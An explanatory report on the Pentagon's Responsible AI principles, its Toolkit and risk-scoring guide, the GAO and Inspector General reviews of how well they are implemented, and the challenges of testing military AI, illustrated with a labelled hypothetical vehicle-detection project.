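# The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit and Testing Processes, and What Reviewers Say of Them

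## What the Pathway and the Toolkit ask of an AI project

Responsible AI is the US Defense Department's approach to making artificial intelligence lawful, safe and trustworthy through design, testing and use. The department (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, applies the approach to combat and non-combat systems. It counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. One long-running example is Maven, begun in 2017, which finds and identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts can turn quickly to unusual activity.

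The approach rests on five AI Ethical Principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. In the wording of DoD's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, slightly condensed, they are:

- *Responsible*: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
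- *Traceable*: the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses over its whole life.
- *Governable*: engineers design the system to do its intended job, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to allow people to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

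Two of the five principles rely on the word "appropriate", and none sets a number that a tester could check. Most of the later paperwork is an attempt to fill that gap. In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary of Defense reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum and set six tenets for putting them into practice: governance, warfighter trust, the AI product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, the Responsible AI ecosystem (work with industry, universities and allies) and the AI workforce. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway ("the Pathway") followed in June 2022. It divides 64 tasks, called lines of effort, among the six tenets and assigns them to named offices. Many of these tasks are to build the tools and processes that AI projects would need in order to follow the principles at each stage.

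The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, is in charge. GAO describes a federated arrangement in which the CDAO writes guidance and policy, and the department's components carry them out and find the people and resources to do so. The components include the military services, combatant commands and defense agencies. One of the first lines of effort they completed was to appoint or hire their own Responsible AI leads. A program manager in the Army or Navy therefore receives this guidance from an office outside the program's own chain of command. Until August 2025, the CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. It is now one level lower and reports to the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

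The Pathway's main product for an individual project is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO announced on November 14, 2023 (CDAO, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, 2023).

### The parts of the Toolkit

The Toolkit is a website with two main parts, a long series of assessment questions called SHIELD and a list of software and documents that help a team answer them. Teams can begin using it at any point in a project, though DoD advises them to start early and return often. The site requires no account and stores no responses, so DoD warns teams that the only copies of their answers are those they save to a file or print as a PDF. The CDAO therefore cannot look up a project's answers on the site and depends on teams to send their files.

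Each item in the assessment has labels that assign it to roles under a scheme called RASCI. One person is *responsible* for doing the work, another is *accountable* and gives final approval, and others *support* the work, are *consulted* before a decision, or are kept *informed*. The roles are adapted from the department's catalog of cyber jobs and include mission commander, program manager, data steward, and test specialist. A data scientist can filter the assessment to show only a data scientist's items. According to CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, the aim is to spare program managers from having to know everything about a program or chase experts for answers. On a team of one or two, the same person holds several roles, but DoD still expects the team to go through all the steps.

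Some items are labelled "gates". A team should settle these before the project moves to its next stage, but *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a briefing by the acting chief of Responsible AI and a Navy officer, describes them as "recommended considerations". Many gates need performance measures and thresholds, which DoD leaves each team to define, reasoning that the team knows its own field. Two projects can therefore pass the same gate at quite different standards. DoD promised benchmarks for common models and uses in later versions of the Toolkit.

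The assessment is organized around statements of concern. Each is a sentence or two about a risk, or an opportunity to improve the system, with an estimate of its likelihood and impact. A team writes these statements early and keeps using them until it retires the system.

SHIELD stands for six kinds of activity: Set Foundations, Hone Operationalizations, Improve & Innovate, Evaluate Status, Log for Traceability and Detect via Continuous Monitoring. They map loosely onto seven project stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, deployment and use. The activities follow the acronym's order only loosely. Logging, for example, comes up at deployment and again during use.

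DoD illustrates the steps with an object detection and tracking project whose team wants to satisfy the "governable" principle. The Toolkit directs the team to tools for competence estimation, which help determine whether the system is fit to judge a given case. One such tool, uncertainty quantification, attaches a measure of uncertainty to each output. Another, out-of-distribution detection, checks whether an input differs from the model's training data. DoD notes that these tools address only part of one clause of the principle, the one about detecting and avoiding unintended consequences.

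The illustration ends there, and the vehicle-spotting project in the following paragraphs is a hypothetical extension of it. The team, its figures and its decisions are invented, and only the instructions the team follows come from the Toolkit.

### Set Foundations and Hone Operationalizations

*Set Foundations* covers the intake stage. According to DoD's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a team starts with similar projects and past incidents, then searches Gamechanger, a repository of the department's legal and policy requirements. It decides which laws and policies apply and records why. It names the senior people accountable for ethical, legal and safety risks, and maps stakeholders by their interest and influence. It then describes the use case, including the root problem, the limits of intended use, the degree of human control, and how anyone would notice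 misuse. By the end, the team should also have a feasibility analysis and the beginnings of a concept of operations, the document that describes how a unit will use the system.

The hypothetical team wants software that marks military vehicles in drone video for an analyst. The team limits the intended use to daylight footage from two regions, requires the analyst to confirm every detection, and rules out linking the software directly to a weapon.

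*Hone Operationalizations* is the longest step and covers both ideation and assessment. The team first turns users' needs into functions, then turns the functions into technical specifications. In the example, "warn the analyst when the scene is unfamiliar" becomes a function that flags unfamiliar frames, and then a specification that the function must flag at least 95 percent of frames from a held-back set of snow scenes, with false alarms on no more than 5 percent of ordinary frames.

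The project team then assesses risk, for which the CDAO supplies a separate document, DoD's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)*. DAGR sorts risks into social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors, and recommends addressing them in a fixed order: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and finally model operation. The reasoning is that a team cannot expect to control a model's behavior if its data are poor.

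Scoring works as follows. The assessors define what would count as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence, and place each risk in one of four bands of probability, from "very unlikely" (about 0 to 20 percent) to "very likely" (about 81 to 100 percent). A matrix turns each pair into a number. The team then chooses to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid the risk, and scores what remains. In one of DAGR's examples, a mitigation moves an extreme risk from likely to very unlikely, and its score drops from 12 to 4. The team adds up the remaining scores within each factor. Where one AI system depends on another, it also adds a share of the other system's risk:

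combined score = own factor total + (strength of dependency × the other system's remaining factor total)

If the second system has a 30 percent dependency on the first, and the first has a remaining social risk total of 7, the second takes on an extra 2.1 points of social risk. If each system influences the other, the team calculates the added risk in both directions, and the dependency percentages can differ.

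DAGR sets no universal limit. Decision makers choose their own, and a team that does not meet the limit should escalate the decision to field the system. One sample threshold requires every risk to score below 6, every factor to total below 30, and the risk of human or environmental harm to be zero. A "very unlikely" risk with an extreme consequence scores 4 and so passes the first test, even though "very unlikely" allows for a chance of nearly one in five. And because each factor's total is the sum of its risk scores, splitting one risk into three entries can raise the total even if the system hasn't changed.

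Suppose the vehicle-spotting team fears that its model will mistake civilian trucks for military vehicles in winter, because its training images contain no snow. It rates this risk as likely and extreme, a 12. It expects that flagging unfamiliar frames and leaving them to the analyst will lower the score to 4. That is within the sample limit for single risks, but a mistaken identification could still contribute to someone's death, so the zero-harm condition is not met and a more senior official has to decide. The team's statement of concern might read: "The model may label civilian trucks as military vehicles in snow, which its training images lack." Alongside the statement, the team would record the score, a priority, the planned mitigation and a way to measure whether the mitigation works.

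The assessment stage, still part of Hone, tests these plans before the team builds much. DoD's *Overview* directs the team to set benchmarks of success and failure for every requirement, statement of concern and mitigation. The team must also decide which kind of error matters more. For the vehicle-spotter, a setting that wrongly marks fewer civilian trucks also misses more military vehicles. The team examines how people collected and labeled the data, whether some classes are too rare, and whether the images match the places of intended use. It records the answers on a data card, including the lack of snow in the example's images. The team must also ask whether AI suits the task and whether it achieves anything that a simpler tool could not. If a statement of concern still lacks an adequate answer, the team returns to the earlier stages.

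### From Improve & Innovate to Detect

In *Improve & Innovate*, the team applies its mitigations and looks for improvements beyond the minimum requirements. The Toolkit's main item at the development stage is to "Instrument AI to Promote Assurance", which means building in ways to produce evidence about the system. The hypothetical team adds the uncertainty measure and the detector of unfamiliar frames from DoD's illustration, collects some winter footage and retrains the model. It then updates the worksheet of concerns. The team repeats this step once the system is in use, when it must keep the data, the model and the users' training up to date.

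The list of tools, which matters most here, has more than 70 entries, ranging from bias detectors and explanation software to templates for documenting data and models. At launch, most were standard open-source products that served as placeholders for tools the department planned to build or buy. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* carries a disclaimer that a listing is neither an endorsement nor an approval. The vehicle-spotting team could find an uncertainty package on the list but would still have to get it through the normal software approval process before installing it.

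In *Evaluate Status*, the team first tests each part alone and the parts together. DoD's *Overview* lists natural disturbances, adversarial attacks, drift in the data, human error and malicious use among the conditions to test against. The team can also use red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, where appropriate. It then repeats the tests under field conditions, on the hardware that units will use, and checks whether training has taught users the system's limits.

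Even if the vehicle-spotter has a good detection rate, the team has to test its warning too, because a model can be confidently wrong. The team runs the system on the held-back snow scenes, footage from a dirty lens and images of decoys, and counts how often the warning appears. It also watches how analysts respond. If they dismiss the warning, the mitigation that lowered the risk score from 12 to 4 does not reduce the risk in practice. The team enters the results in the test record and revises the risk score accordingly.

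In *Log for Traceability*, the team organizes its records and sets up ways for people to report trouble. The measures in DoD's *Overview* include a portal for flagging concerns, whistleblower protection, a process for finding the root causes of failures, and audits of the system, its parts and its users. Senior leaders get a dashboard. The team revises its model and data cards, its concept of operations and its security review, and later adds lessons and near misses to shared repositories. For example, if an analyst notices that the model has marked a snow-covered farm truck as military, the team files the error as a near miss so that other projects with similar footage can learn from it.

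*Detect via Continuous Monitoring* lasts as long as the system is in service. The team watches for falling performance, changes in the setting, and new or unintended uses. It also monitors users, whose own skills may fade as they rely on the software. DoD's *Overview* calls for procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways, along with regular updates to the statements of concern and a plan for retirement. In the example, a unit takes the software to a third region, and the share of flagged frames rises from 2 to 15 percent. Under its procedure, the team then switches off automatic marking, returns to manual review and retrains the software. The switch-off addresses the second half of "governable", which the uncertainty tools could not address.

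### What force the Toolkit has

The principles and the Pathway are department policy, issued by the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary. DoD calls the Toolkit voluntary and states that it does not, in itself, "possess any legal or policy authority". A team can skip it without breaking a rule, but the AI Ethical Principles still apply to the team's system. DAGR is also voluntary, and its questions are not go/no-go criteria.

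The completed paperwork can nevertheless be useful in binding reviews. DoD says the Toolkit will supply useful documentation and help address concerns raised in legal reviews and in reviews for an authority to operate, the security approval that software needs before it may run on a government network. Reviewers do not have to accept the paperwork as sufficient, and the vehicle-spotting team would still have to obtain its authority to operate separately.

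The closest link is to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 revision requires projects to show that they have plans to ensure consistency with the AI Ethical Principles and the Pathway, and a completed Toolkit assessment is one possible way to do so. When an autonomous weapon requires senior review under the directive, officials review it before formal development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. The vehicle-spotter would not need senior review in its original form because it only advises an analyst. If a later program built it into a weapon that could select and engage targets by itself, the directive would apply, and the limits recorded at intake would show how far the new use departed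 from the original one.

The CDAO hoped to put the same consistency requirement into other policies, and Johnson and Hanna listed using Directive 3000.09 as a "pathfinder" for this among the Toolkit's priorities. If many policies had adopted the requirement, a voluntary assessment might have become the easiest way to meet several mandatory ones.

### Versions since 2023

The CDAO planned from the start to adapt the Toolkit to particular uses. By February 2024 it had made a version for NATO and was planning others for Directive 3000.09 reviews, acquisition and generative AI. The generative AI version became public in December 2024. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it turns a departmental memorandum on governing generative AI into assessments and tools for leaders of those projects.

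The vocabulary has shifted since then. In a September slide deck, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, Johnson (2025) presented the Toolkit as a way to document an assurance case, meaning the organized evidence that justifies confidence in a system. He paired it with a portal where projects could share tools and documents for reuse. A later web edition of the assessment, DoD's *RAI Toolkit*, keeps the seven life-cycle stages but drops the SHIELD labels from the headings of the final stage. The questions in that stage are almost word for word the same.

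The current product is the AI Assurance Toolkit, which CDAO's *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit* describes as a self-evaluation resource for projects at any stage. It is still aligned with the AI Ethical Principles and is available on networks cleared for public and for more sensitive unclassified information. The description differs only slightly from the one in CDAO's *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit*, the page under the former name. The newer version replaces "Responsible AI best practices" with "AI assurance best practices", omits the phrase "minimum viable product", and shortens the "potential risks and ethical considerations" that teams identify to "potential risks". Both descriptions use the department's newer name, so the toolkit's title probably changed after September 2025.

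It is hard to tell from these edits whether the assessment itself has become narrower, but the policy around it has changed. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued an AI strategy that put speed first. GAO reports that the strategy clarified that Responsible AI means using models free from usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made objectivity a primary criterion for buying models. Neither point is among the five principles of 2020, on which the Toolkit is still based.

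## What GAO and the Inspector General found

Two government watchdogs, the department's own Inspector General and GAO, have reviewed how far the department has carried out these plans. The Inspector General published its review in November 2024, and GAO published its review on October 14, 2026. Both found the processes only partly in place. They looked mainly at offices, documents and staffing, so their findings don't show whether projects that complete the Toolkit have safer or more reliable systems.

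### GAO's survey of ten projects

In a report accompanying the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2025, a Senate committee asked GAO to review how the department was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance. GAO interviewed officials and surveyed 10 components about one AI use case each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five military services (Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force), Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, and three agencies that deal with military intelligence, mapping and imagery, and threat reduction. The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

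GAO cautioned that the results do not generalize to the whole department. The ten cases are less than 3 percent of the department's 378 reported uses of AI, and CDAO officials thought the true total was higher. The results also rely on what the components reported about themselves.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes between them give the main answers:

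| What the component reported about its case | Components, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| At least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| Oversight bodies established in guidance, or steps toward them | 9 |
| Steps to establish oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| Risks identified in operational use | 6 (the other 4 had identified none) |
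| No requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The last row is probably the most serious. Requirements set out what a developer must deliver and what a tester must check, and requirements validation, one of the six tenets, is meant to include Responsible AI in them. A team without Responsible AI requirements may still build a reliable system, since it would test for accuracy and safety as part of ordinary engineering. But nobody later in the process has to check whether an operator can switch the system off or whether its data can be audited.

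Timing may partly explain this. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. Under the Toolkit, teams write technical specifications only after settling the use case. Czyz also noted that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a department instruction, although the department has signaled that components should implement them.

The early stage of some projects may also explain why some of the three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor the outputs. Even so, monitoring is hard to add at the end, because a team has to decide in advance what to log, which changes should raise an alarm and who will respond.

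The row on risks is harder to interpret. The Toolkit asks teams to identify risks, and DAGR's six factors are so broad that almost any team should find some. NPR nevertheless reports the row as a sign of danger. The four components that had identified no risks may have unusually safe systems, or they may not have looked yet.

Nearly all the components had at least begun to set up oversight, though to varying degrees. Because the finding refers to oversight set up "in guidance," it doesn't show how active that oversight was. A board with a written mandate might meet every month or not at all.

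Some components also described practical obstacles. Bot Mutiny recounts that the Marine Corps said in its response that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Many of the most consequential military uses of AI are likely to be in that environment. The Air Force said in its response that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A program office cannot properly fill in a data card for such a model unless the contract gives it a right to the information.

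### Unfinished tasks, vacant posts and a lapsed council

By April 2026, almost four years after the Pathway appeared, CDAO records listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as incomplete. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's own management plan, which set goals of 56 percent complete by fiscal year 2024, 76 percent by 2025 and 84 percent by 2026. The 35 finished lines are about 55 percent of the total, just short of the 2024 goal. To reach 84 percent by the end of September 2026, the department would have had to finish 19 more in about five months.

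The percentage is a rough guide because it gives the same weight to appointing a Responsible AI lead as to building a testing tool. Bureaucracy Times also reports that GAO found the CDAO tracked whether tasks were completed but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI itself. One such metric could be the share of fielded systems with working monitoring. Without such metrics, the department could complete all 64 lines and still not know whether its projects had changed.

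Understaffing is one likely reason for the slow progress. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and for removing policy and regulatory barriers. A 2023 memorandum authorized 10 positions for this work, including an AI ethicist. NPR and *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) both report that three of them were filled as of February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during the restructuring that followed the office's move in August 2025.

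The federated arrangement leaves the review of 378 projects to the components rather than to three people. Two other CDAO branches also work on Responsible AI. According to GAO, the Policy Branch runs interagency "sandboxes" that compare AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps and risks, and the other branch plans to collect lessons from Responsible AI tools and share them across the department. But the components depend on the CDAO for expertise. Officials told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them apply Responsible AI, and the vacancies are in the division best placed to provide such people.

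The other channel for sharing expertise is the Responsible AI Working Council, which has been the components' permanent working-level forum since May 2021. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials attributed the lapse to competing work, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

Bot Mutiny reports GAO's finding that, while the council was not meeting, officials from four components ran into Responsible AI problems that they thought collaboration would have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway, and the Air Force had difficulty learning about other components' practices while building its own governance structure. GAO conducted almost all of its survey in the same period, so the results may show the components when central support was at a low point. The council has met since then but still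 has no charter setting its roles, responsibilities or meeting schedule, and GAO considers it at risk of lapsing again.

GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that it address the Responsible AI workforce needs. The department agreed with both recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had implemented neither by October 22, but that was only eight days after publication. The record on older recommendations is more informative, and it led GAO to ask Congress to consider directing the department to carry out what GAO had already recommended on similar AI issues.

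One of these recommendations, from GAO's 2022 review of the department's AI strategies, is to define the roles and responsibilities of the military services and other organizations that work together on AI. The department accepted it at the time, but it is the only one of the review's seven recommendations that remains open. In September 2024, officials expected to publish a CDAO charter the next month and a broader "capstone" directive after it. In August 2026, they were still coordinating the capstone and an update to the charter, with completion estimated for April 2027, five years after the recommendation.

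The others concern the workforce. In December 2023, GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. Two of the report's three recommendations, to assign responsibility for this work and to set a timeline for it, remain open. The department has partly addressed the third, to make its personnel plans consistent. It planned to code AI work roles in its personnel systems by September 2026 and finish the remaining steps by March 2027, but said it needed more money to do so.

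In another report, on how federal agencies buy AI, GAO described a related weakness. Defense officials said they were not prepared to collect lessons learned from AI purchases because department policy did not require it. Those lessons would include useful contract terms on testing and data rights. The Air Force would need such terms to inspect the inner workings of a supplier's model.

### The Inspector General's evaluation

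The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) covers only the CDAO's strategy and policy. The evaluators had also planned to examine how the office acquires and develops AI products, but when they saw that basic policy documents were missing, they left acquisition for a possible later evaluation.

They interviewed officials from the CDAO, the department's Chief Information Officer, the office for privacy and civil liberties, and the office for administration and management. They did not interview anyone from an AI program. They listed the Toolkit among the documents they consulted, but did not test it or ask whether teams used it. Their findings therefore concern who is in charge of AI policy and whether the department has written that down.

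The main finding was that the CDAO's charter was late. In February 2022 the Deputy Secretary ordered a directive setting out the office's responsibilities and authority, due by June 1 of that year. In June 2024 the directive and its implementing instruction were still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed across the department and a staff shortage in the administrative office that publishes policy.

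The delay had some practical effects. The CDAO was responsible for "enabling digital infrastructure" and the Chief Information Officer for information systems, but the two offices disagreed about what counted as infrastructure, and each worried that its work overlapped with the other's. The evaluators also found more than 60 directives, memoranda and other authoritative documents still assigned to the four organizations that had merged into the CDAO in 2022. The new drafts would have absorbed or canceled only six. These outdated assignments could make the Toolkit's opening step harder for a project team, which has to work out which policies apply and might find that the office named in one of them no longer exists.

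The DoD Inspector General's second finding, which was more open to dispute, was that without an approved implementation plan, the CDAO might not be able to manage the execution of the department's 2023 strategy for adopting data, analytics and AI. The strategy required the CDAO to write the plan, which was also still a draft in June 2024.

John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, called this inaccurate. He said the office had already emailed implementation guidance to data leaders across the department and was following it. He argued that the guidance did not need separate formal approval because the signed strategy already gave the CDAO authority to lead the work. In his letter, he dated the email to March 2023, which cannot be right because the strategy was published that November. GAO dates the guidance to March 2024. The evaluators' records show that a working group with representatives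 from 44 organizations met twice in spring 2024 and produced a work plan, which gives his argument some support.

Turner agreed it was "credible" that the department may not be getting the full benefits of AI, but he objected to blaming the missing plan and proposed citing the department's "organizationally siloed structure" instead. The Inspector General declined because it had gathered no evidence on that question. The CDAO then supplied the finished guidance, and the Inspector General closed the recommendation. The dispute over the plan was largely about whether working guidance counted before it was final. In his letter, Turner did not contest the finding that the charter was late.

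### What has happened since

The charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect on November 18, 2024, four days after the Inspector General's report. It puts the CDAO in charge of AI assurance strategy, guidance and policy, including the application of the AI Ethical Principles, and requires the office to develop methods and tools for testing AI. Within its areas of responsibility, the CDAO may issue department instructions, which have authority that the voluntary Toolkit lacks.

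David Edwards, a division director in the Inspector General's office, told Federal News Network that the charter "goes a long way" toward explaining the CDAO's role. But the charter canceled only four memoranda and one directive, leaving the cleanup of older documents largely undone. The implementing instruction was still under review, and Edwards expected it shortly. The Inspector General will not close the remaining recommendation until the department publishes that instruction.

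Nine months later, the charter was out of date. It places the CDAO directly under the Secretary of Defense, but on August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the office moved under the research and engineering chief.

In its announcement, CDAO (2025) said the move would accelerate AI adoption across the department. Feinberg's memorandum cited closer ties between research, engineering and operational use. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the change "an effective demotion". It reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the move would signal to the force that AI was not a priority, while supporters argued that it would connect laboratory work to battlefield use under one leader.

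Critics can point to the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military and once reported to the same under secretary. Senior defense officials reportedly thought this arrangement had weakened the unit's influence, and Congress later ordered its director to report directly to the Secretary. Most of this debate is about the CDAO's power to spread AI. For Responsible AI, the evidence so far is mixed. The restructuring has made it harder to fill the seven vacant posts, but the Working Council resumed meeting in the month of the move.

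In November 2026 the Pentagon also renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. It said the office's mission would stay the same and existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the department to give the public more information about the renamed office, as the CDAO used to do.

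On June 29, 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on open recommendations from five earlier reports. These are the 2024 evaluation of the CDAO, a classified report on how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has integrated Maven, a classified report on language technology in the intelligence agencies, and two reports on quantum technologies. The open recommendation for the CDAO concerns the charter, its implementing instruction and the backlog of old documents. The evaluators may revise their objective as they go, but the follow-up as announced does not cover the Toolkit or the AI projects that might use it.

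## Testing and evaluation, and the views of CSET and CNAS

Testing and evaluation checks whether an AI system works, which neither watchdog did. It also examines how a system fails and whether it suits its intended use. The military services have decades of experience testing aircraft, vehicles and conventional software, but some of their methods don't work for AI.

### Why AI is hard to test

A defense official told the reporter Jon Harper that testers can judge a truck's reliability by driving it 5,000 miles around a track, but that this doesn't work for an autonomous ground vehicle. Such a vehicle might complete every lap and still fail at the first junction that differs from its training data.

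Reading the code doesn't help much either. In conventional software, engineers can trace the rules that produce each result. But a neural network learns from data, and its behavior depends on as many as trillions of numerical parameters, according to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

A system that performs well in one setting may not do so in another. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports an example that Josh Wallin, a CNAS scholar, gave at a 2025 event. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's autonomous dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. The agency then put the program in a real plane, with a test pilot on board who could take control. Many of the novel behaviors that had excited people in simulation led the pilots to switch the program off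 and end the test.

Frequent updates also make testing harder. Jack Shanahan, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's first director, said at the same event that the military used to upgrade software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. AI updates may come within hours or days. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) reports that the Navy has already shown that it can update combat software during a deployment. A test result for one version may not hold for the next, but delaying updates is also risky, because a model that isn't updated during a conflict becomes outdated. Shanahan suggested qualifying some people in each unit to test AI in the field.

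A system's performance also depends on how people react to it. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks warns that operators may defer too readily to a language model because it gives fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. They may also learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has mapped how it fails. Testers therefore need to measure how often operators accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones, as well as how often the model is right. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors AI's effects on its users. A former senior military official suggested to the outlet that the pace of deployment may be the reason.

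### What the CDAO built

The CDAO aimed its testing guidance at people who know how to test but not how AI works. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a slide deck, sets the goal of getting such testers about 80 to 90 percent of the way to a solution. The guidance consists of four frameworks, each for a different level of testing. For the hypothetical vehicle-spotter, they would raise questions like these:

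- *AI model*: How often does the model mark a civilian truck as military?
- *Systems integration*: Do the marks still appear in the right place when the video feed stutters?
- *Human systems integration*: Do analysts notice the warning about unfamiliar scenes, and do they make better decisions with the software than without it?
- *Operational testing*: Does the software still help on a realistic mission, against an enemy who uses decoys?

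In July 2026, the CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a self-assessment page, still linked to all four frameworks. Testers can also use the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which includes advice on matching users' trust to what a system can do. The research and engineering office wrote the guidebook before it began overseeing the CDAO.

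The frameworks explain what to test, and the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) provides software for running the tests. JATIC is a collection of Python libraries from companies and universities, some of them existing open-source packages. One library alters images to simulate operating conditions. Others attack a model with adversarial inputs, highlight the parts of an image that influenced its prediction, or look for labeling errors in the data. Another turns the results into a PowerPoint report. For teams without their own infrastructure, a platform called RAVEN bundles open-source tools for running tests and tracking model versions.

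JATIC is open to people with military, government or federally funded research center email addresses. It tests only models, beginning with those that classify images or detect objects, because such tools are useful across many missions. The vehicle-spotting team could therefore use it to study the model's errors in snow, but not to find out whether analysts heed the warning. The CDAO's self-assessment page still listed JATIC in July 2026, though a listing doesn't show how many programs use it.

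The CDAO has also helped individual programs with testing, and some of its lessons do not fit easily with the Toolkit's guidance to set measures and thresholds early. According to the slides, a program's first metrics will not be the right ones, and its first division of data between training and testing will almost certainly be wrong. The CDAO advises teams to save data for later tests and keep revising their metrics. Teams would therefore do better to treat thresholds from the assessment stage as provisional, since a team that never revises them may be testing for the wrong thing.

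The CDAO tried crowdsourced red-teaming for generative AI, beginning with an AI Bias Bounty in January 2024, which CDO Magazine's *DoD to Evaluate CDAO’s Adoption of AI* (2024) mentions. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) describes a later pilot that covered two medical uses: summarizing clinical notes and answering questions as an advisory chatbot. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tried three well-known language models on fictional cases and recorded over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics.

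The officials did not name the models, and a count of potential problems doesn't show how often each occurs. The planned benchmark datasets would be the more lasting benefit, since the department could use them to evaluate future vendors. In January 2025 the CDAO was also writing a playbook so that other components could run their own exercises.

Scale AI began related work for the CDAO in February 2024. The company usually compares a model's answers with known correct ones, but a language model can word a correct answer in many ways, and small differences in wording may change the meaning. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the company therefore planned to create "holdout datasets" with help from defense insiders. Developers keep holdout data out of training so that a model can't have memorized them. The company also planned benchmarks tailored to defense uses. These plans do not appear to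 have closed the gap, because the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* finds that the department lacks standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.

The department also planned to try out the Toolkit itself. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a summary of budget documents, lists several pilots and validation exercises for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, some with international partners. The budget line that covers them fell from $13.0 million in 2024 to $9.3 million in 2025, and the department requested nothing for 2026. It was moving Responsible AI funding elsewhere and handing some of the work to other parts of the CDAO, so the pilots may have continued. The generative AI version of the Toolkit, at least, was still available in July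 2026 from CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* web page.

### CSET on the department's terms

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote about the AI Ethical Principles in *A Common Language for Responsible AI* (2022), before the Toolkit existed. She argued that some of the principles are a problem for testers because they combine properties that engineers have to verify separately.

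The "Reliable" principle, for example, covers safety, security and effectiveness. Testers may attack the system to check its security, or cut its communications to see whether it stays safe. The principle also does not single out consistency over time, which is what engineers usually mean by reliability. In Probasco's example, a model at first recognizes mobile missile carriers correctly 99.99 percent of the time, but later only 98 percent. Its error rate has risen 200-fold, from one in 10,000 to one in 50, and a single test before fielding would have missed the change.

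She proposed borrowing most of the vocabulary from a draft framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department would adopt six NIST terms: accuracy, robustness, transparency, explainability, interpretability and privacy. Robustness, for example, is the ability to maintain performance under varied circumstances, which matters in war because an enemy will look for conditions that make the system fail. Narrower NIST terms would replace "reliable", "governable" and "equitable".

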